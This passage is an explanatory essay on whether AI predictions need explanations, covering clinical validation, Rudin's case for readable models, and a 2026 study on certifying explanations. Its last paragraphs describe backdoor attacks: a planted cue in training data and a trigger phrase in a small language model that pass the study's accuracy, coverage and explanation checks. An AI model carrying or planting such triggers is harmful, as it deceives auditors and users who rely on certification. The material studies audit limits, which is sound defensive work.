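Some researchers think that medicine can do without explanations of individual predictions. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that clinicians can't use current explanation methods to judge whether to rely on a particular prediction. A heat map may highlight the right part of an X-ray without showing which feature there affected the prediction, and the clinician may assume it was the one she would have looked for. They recommended validating models thoroughly, including on data from other hospitals, and warned against making explanations a condition for using AI in clinics.

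Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in the same year that doctors can be justified in trusting an opaque algorithm if it reliably gives correct results. Evidence of reliability can come from technical validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and the algorithm's track record. They added that a reliable result doesn't settle what the doctor ought to do with it.

These arguments are about trusting predictions and Gan and colleagues' is about trusting explanations, so both could be right. A hospital that uses a well-tested model and shows no heat maps has no explanations to stabilise. This may be the better choice for a clinician checking one prediction, because a heat map can look reassuring even when the model has become less accurate.

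One reply is that good average performance can hide poor performance on some patients. If a model is 60 percent accurate for one patient in 20 and 96.8 percent accurate for the rest, its overall accuracy is 95 percent. Researchers can find the problem without explanations by testing that group separately, but only if they think to do so. A faithful explanation might help them find it, for example by showing that the model relies on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. Validation at another hospital would reveal the fault only if that hospital's images lacked the mark or the mark meant something different there.

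Another reply is that people need explanations for more than deciding whether to trust a prediction. American law entitles a refused loan applicant to the reasons for the refusal, and she needs them to find out whether the lender recorded her income wrongly. The lender can't meet that need by showing her that its model is 95 percent accurate.

### Using models that people can read

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin proposed using readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She argued that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because one that reproduced the model exactly would make the model unnecessary. She also argued that readable models often predict about as well as black boxes on tabular data with meaningful features.

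The objection about faithfulness applies most strongly to an explanation that substitutes for the whole model. A narrower explanation, such as a claim about how one change would affect an applicant's score, can be correct even if it is incomplete.

Her proposal suits lending well, because readable credit models remain competitive and a lender can see exactly how the model reached its score. It would prevent Alice's problem, since the lender wouldn't need to estimate anything by sampling. But the lender would still have to choose which reasons to give. The applicant with 40 points for payment history and 10 for savings was refused under a readable scorecard, and two permitted methods still gave different answers about her main problem. Retraining can also change a readable model's weights, as Gan and colleagues found with linear models.

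The case for a readable model is harder to make when it is less accurate, which is more likely with images than with tables. Suppose a readable model misses 12 of every 100 cancers and a black box misses 8. To justify choosing the readable one, a hospital would need to show that doctors catch at least four extra errors per 100 cancers because they can follow its reasoning. Where the two models are equally accurate, Rudin's argument is strong, because the readable one lets doctors check more.

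### Certifying explanations separately from predictions

A recent proposal keeps black boxes but tests their explanations as well as their predictions. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, start with a theorem about what validation can miss. Suppose that a sound model gives a case $x$ the score $s(x)$, and that a compromised model gives it

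$$s'(x) = s(x) + Wv,$$

where $v$ is 1 if the case contains a certain cue, such as a rare phrase, and 0 otherwise. If none of the test cases contain the cue, the two models give identical outputs on all of them. No measure based on those outputs, including accuracy, can tell the models apart. Once the cue starts to appear, the compromised model's score shifts by $W$ and its decisions can change. In a simulation by Shakhovska and colleagues, accuracy in use was 0.82 for the sound model and as low as 0.41 for the compromised one, although they had the same test results.

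The models differ in how sensitive they are to the cue. Shakhovska and colleagues therefore list a model's sensitivity to every feature in a profile $\varphi$ and compare it with a reference profile $\varphi_0$. In their experiments, they measure the difference as

$$S = 1-\cos(\varphi,\varphi_0),$$

which is 0 if the profiles have the same proportions. On their main dataset, a model passes only if $S$ is at most 0.20 and its predictions also pass a separate test. They call the range of conditions in which a model passes both its competence envelope.

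Suppose the sound model has weights of 3 and 4 on two features and 0 on the cue. If the compromised model gives the cue a weight of 5, $S$ is 0.29 and the model fails. With a weight of 3, $S$ is 0.14 and the model passes, although 3 points could still change many decisions.

Shakhovska and colleagues call closeness to the reference profile "fidelity", but the compromised model's profile describes that model correctly. Their certificate tests whether the explanation stays close to that of a trusted model, which is a form of retraining stability. If the trusted model gave the cue the same weight, $S$ would be 0.

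They also conclude that nobody can certify a model against such faults before deployment without access to its inner workings, which an auditor lacks when a company offers the model only through an online service. The theorem doesn't show this for a service that accepts any input, because the auditor could add the cue to a test case and see whether the score changes, though she wouldn't know which cue to try.

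The main experiment used 30,066 messages from Telegram channels reporting on war. The models predicted from the text which messages people would forward most. For each prediction, the model gave a set of possible answers designed to contain the right one 90 percent of the time, and the researchers measured how often the set contained it (the coverage). For models trained on 2,400 messages, coverage fell from 0.93 in January to 0.82 in May, while the explanations hardly changed. When the researchers instead cut the training set from 4,000 messages to 300, $S$ rose from 0.13 to 0.33 but coverage was still 0.91. The pattern was similar for 36,642 Reddit posts about climate. This is good evidence that the two tests detect different problems and that neither can replace the other.

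The evidence that the certificate catches sabotage is weaker. In one test, the researchers planted a rare cue in some of the training messages so that the model learned to associate it with heavy forwarding. Adding the cue to other messages then fooled the model 88 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for a model trained without it. Coverage stayed at 0.90 and accuracy on similarly altered data rose from 0.73 to 0.89, so the model would have appeared to improve on the usual checks. $S$ also rose, from 0.10 to 0.18, but stayed below the limit of 0.20 used for the same collection of messages, so an auditor applying that limit would have certified the sabotaged model.

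The certificate failed more clearly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. After similar sabotage, a trigger phrase made the model give the wrong answer almost every time, but neither its coverage nor its explanations on ordinary messages revealed the fault. The explanation method scores only the words in the messages it receives, so it cannot score a trigger that appears in none of them. Shakhovska and colleagues report this as a limit of their approach. To find such a fault, an auditor would need test messages containing the trigger, which an attacker has every reason to keep secret.
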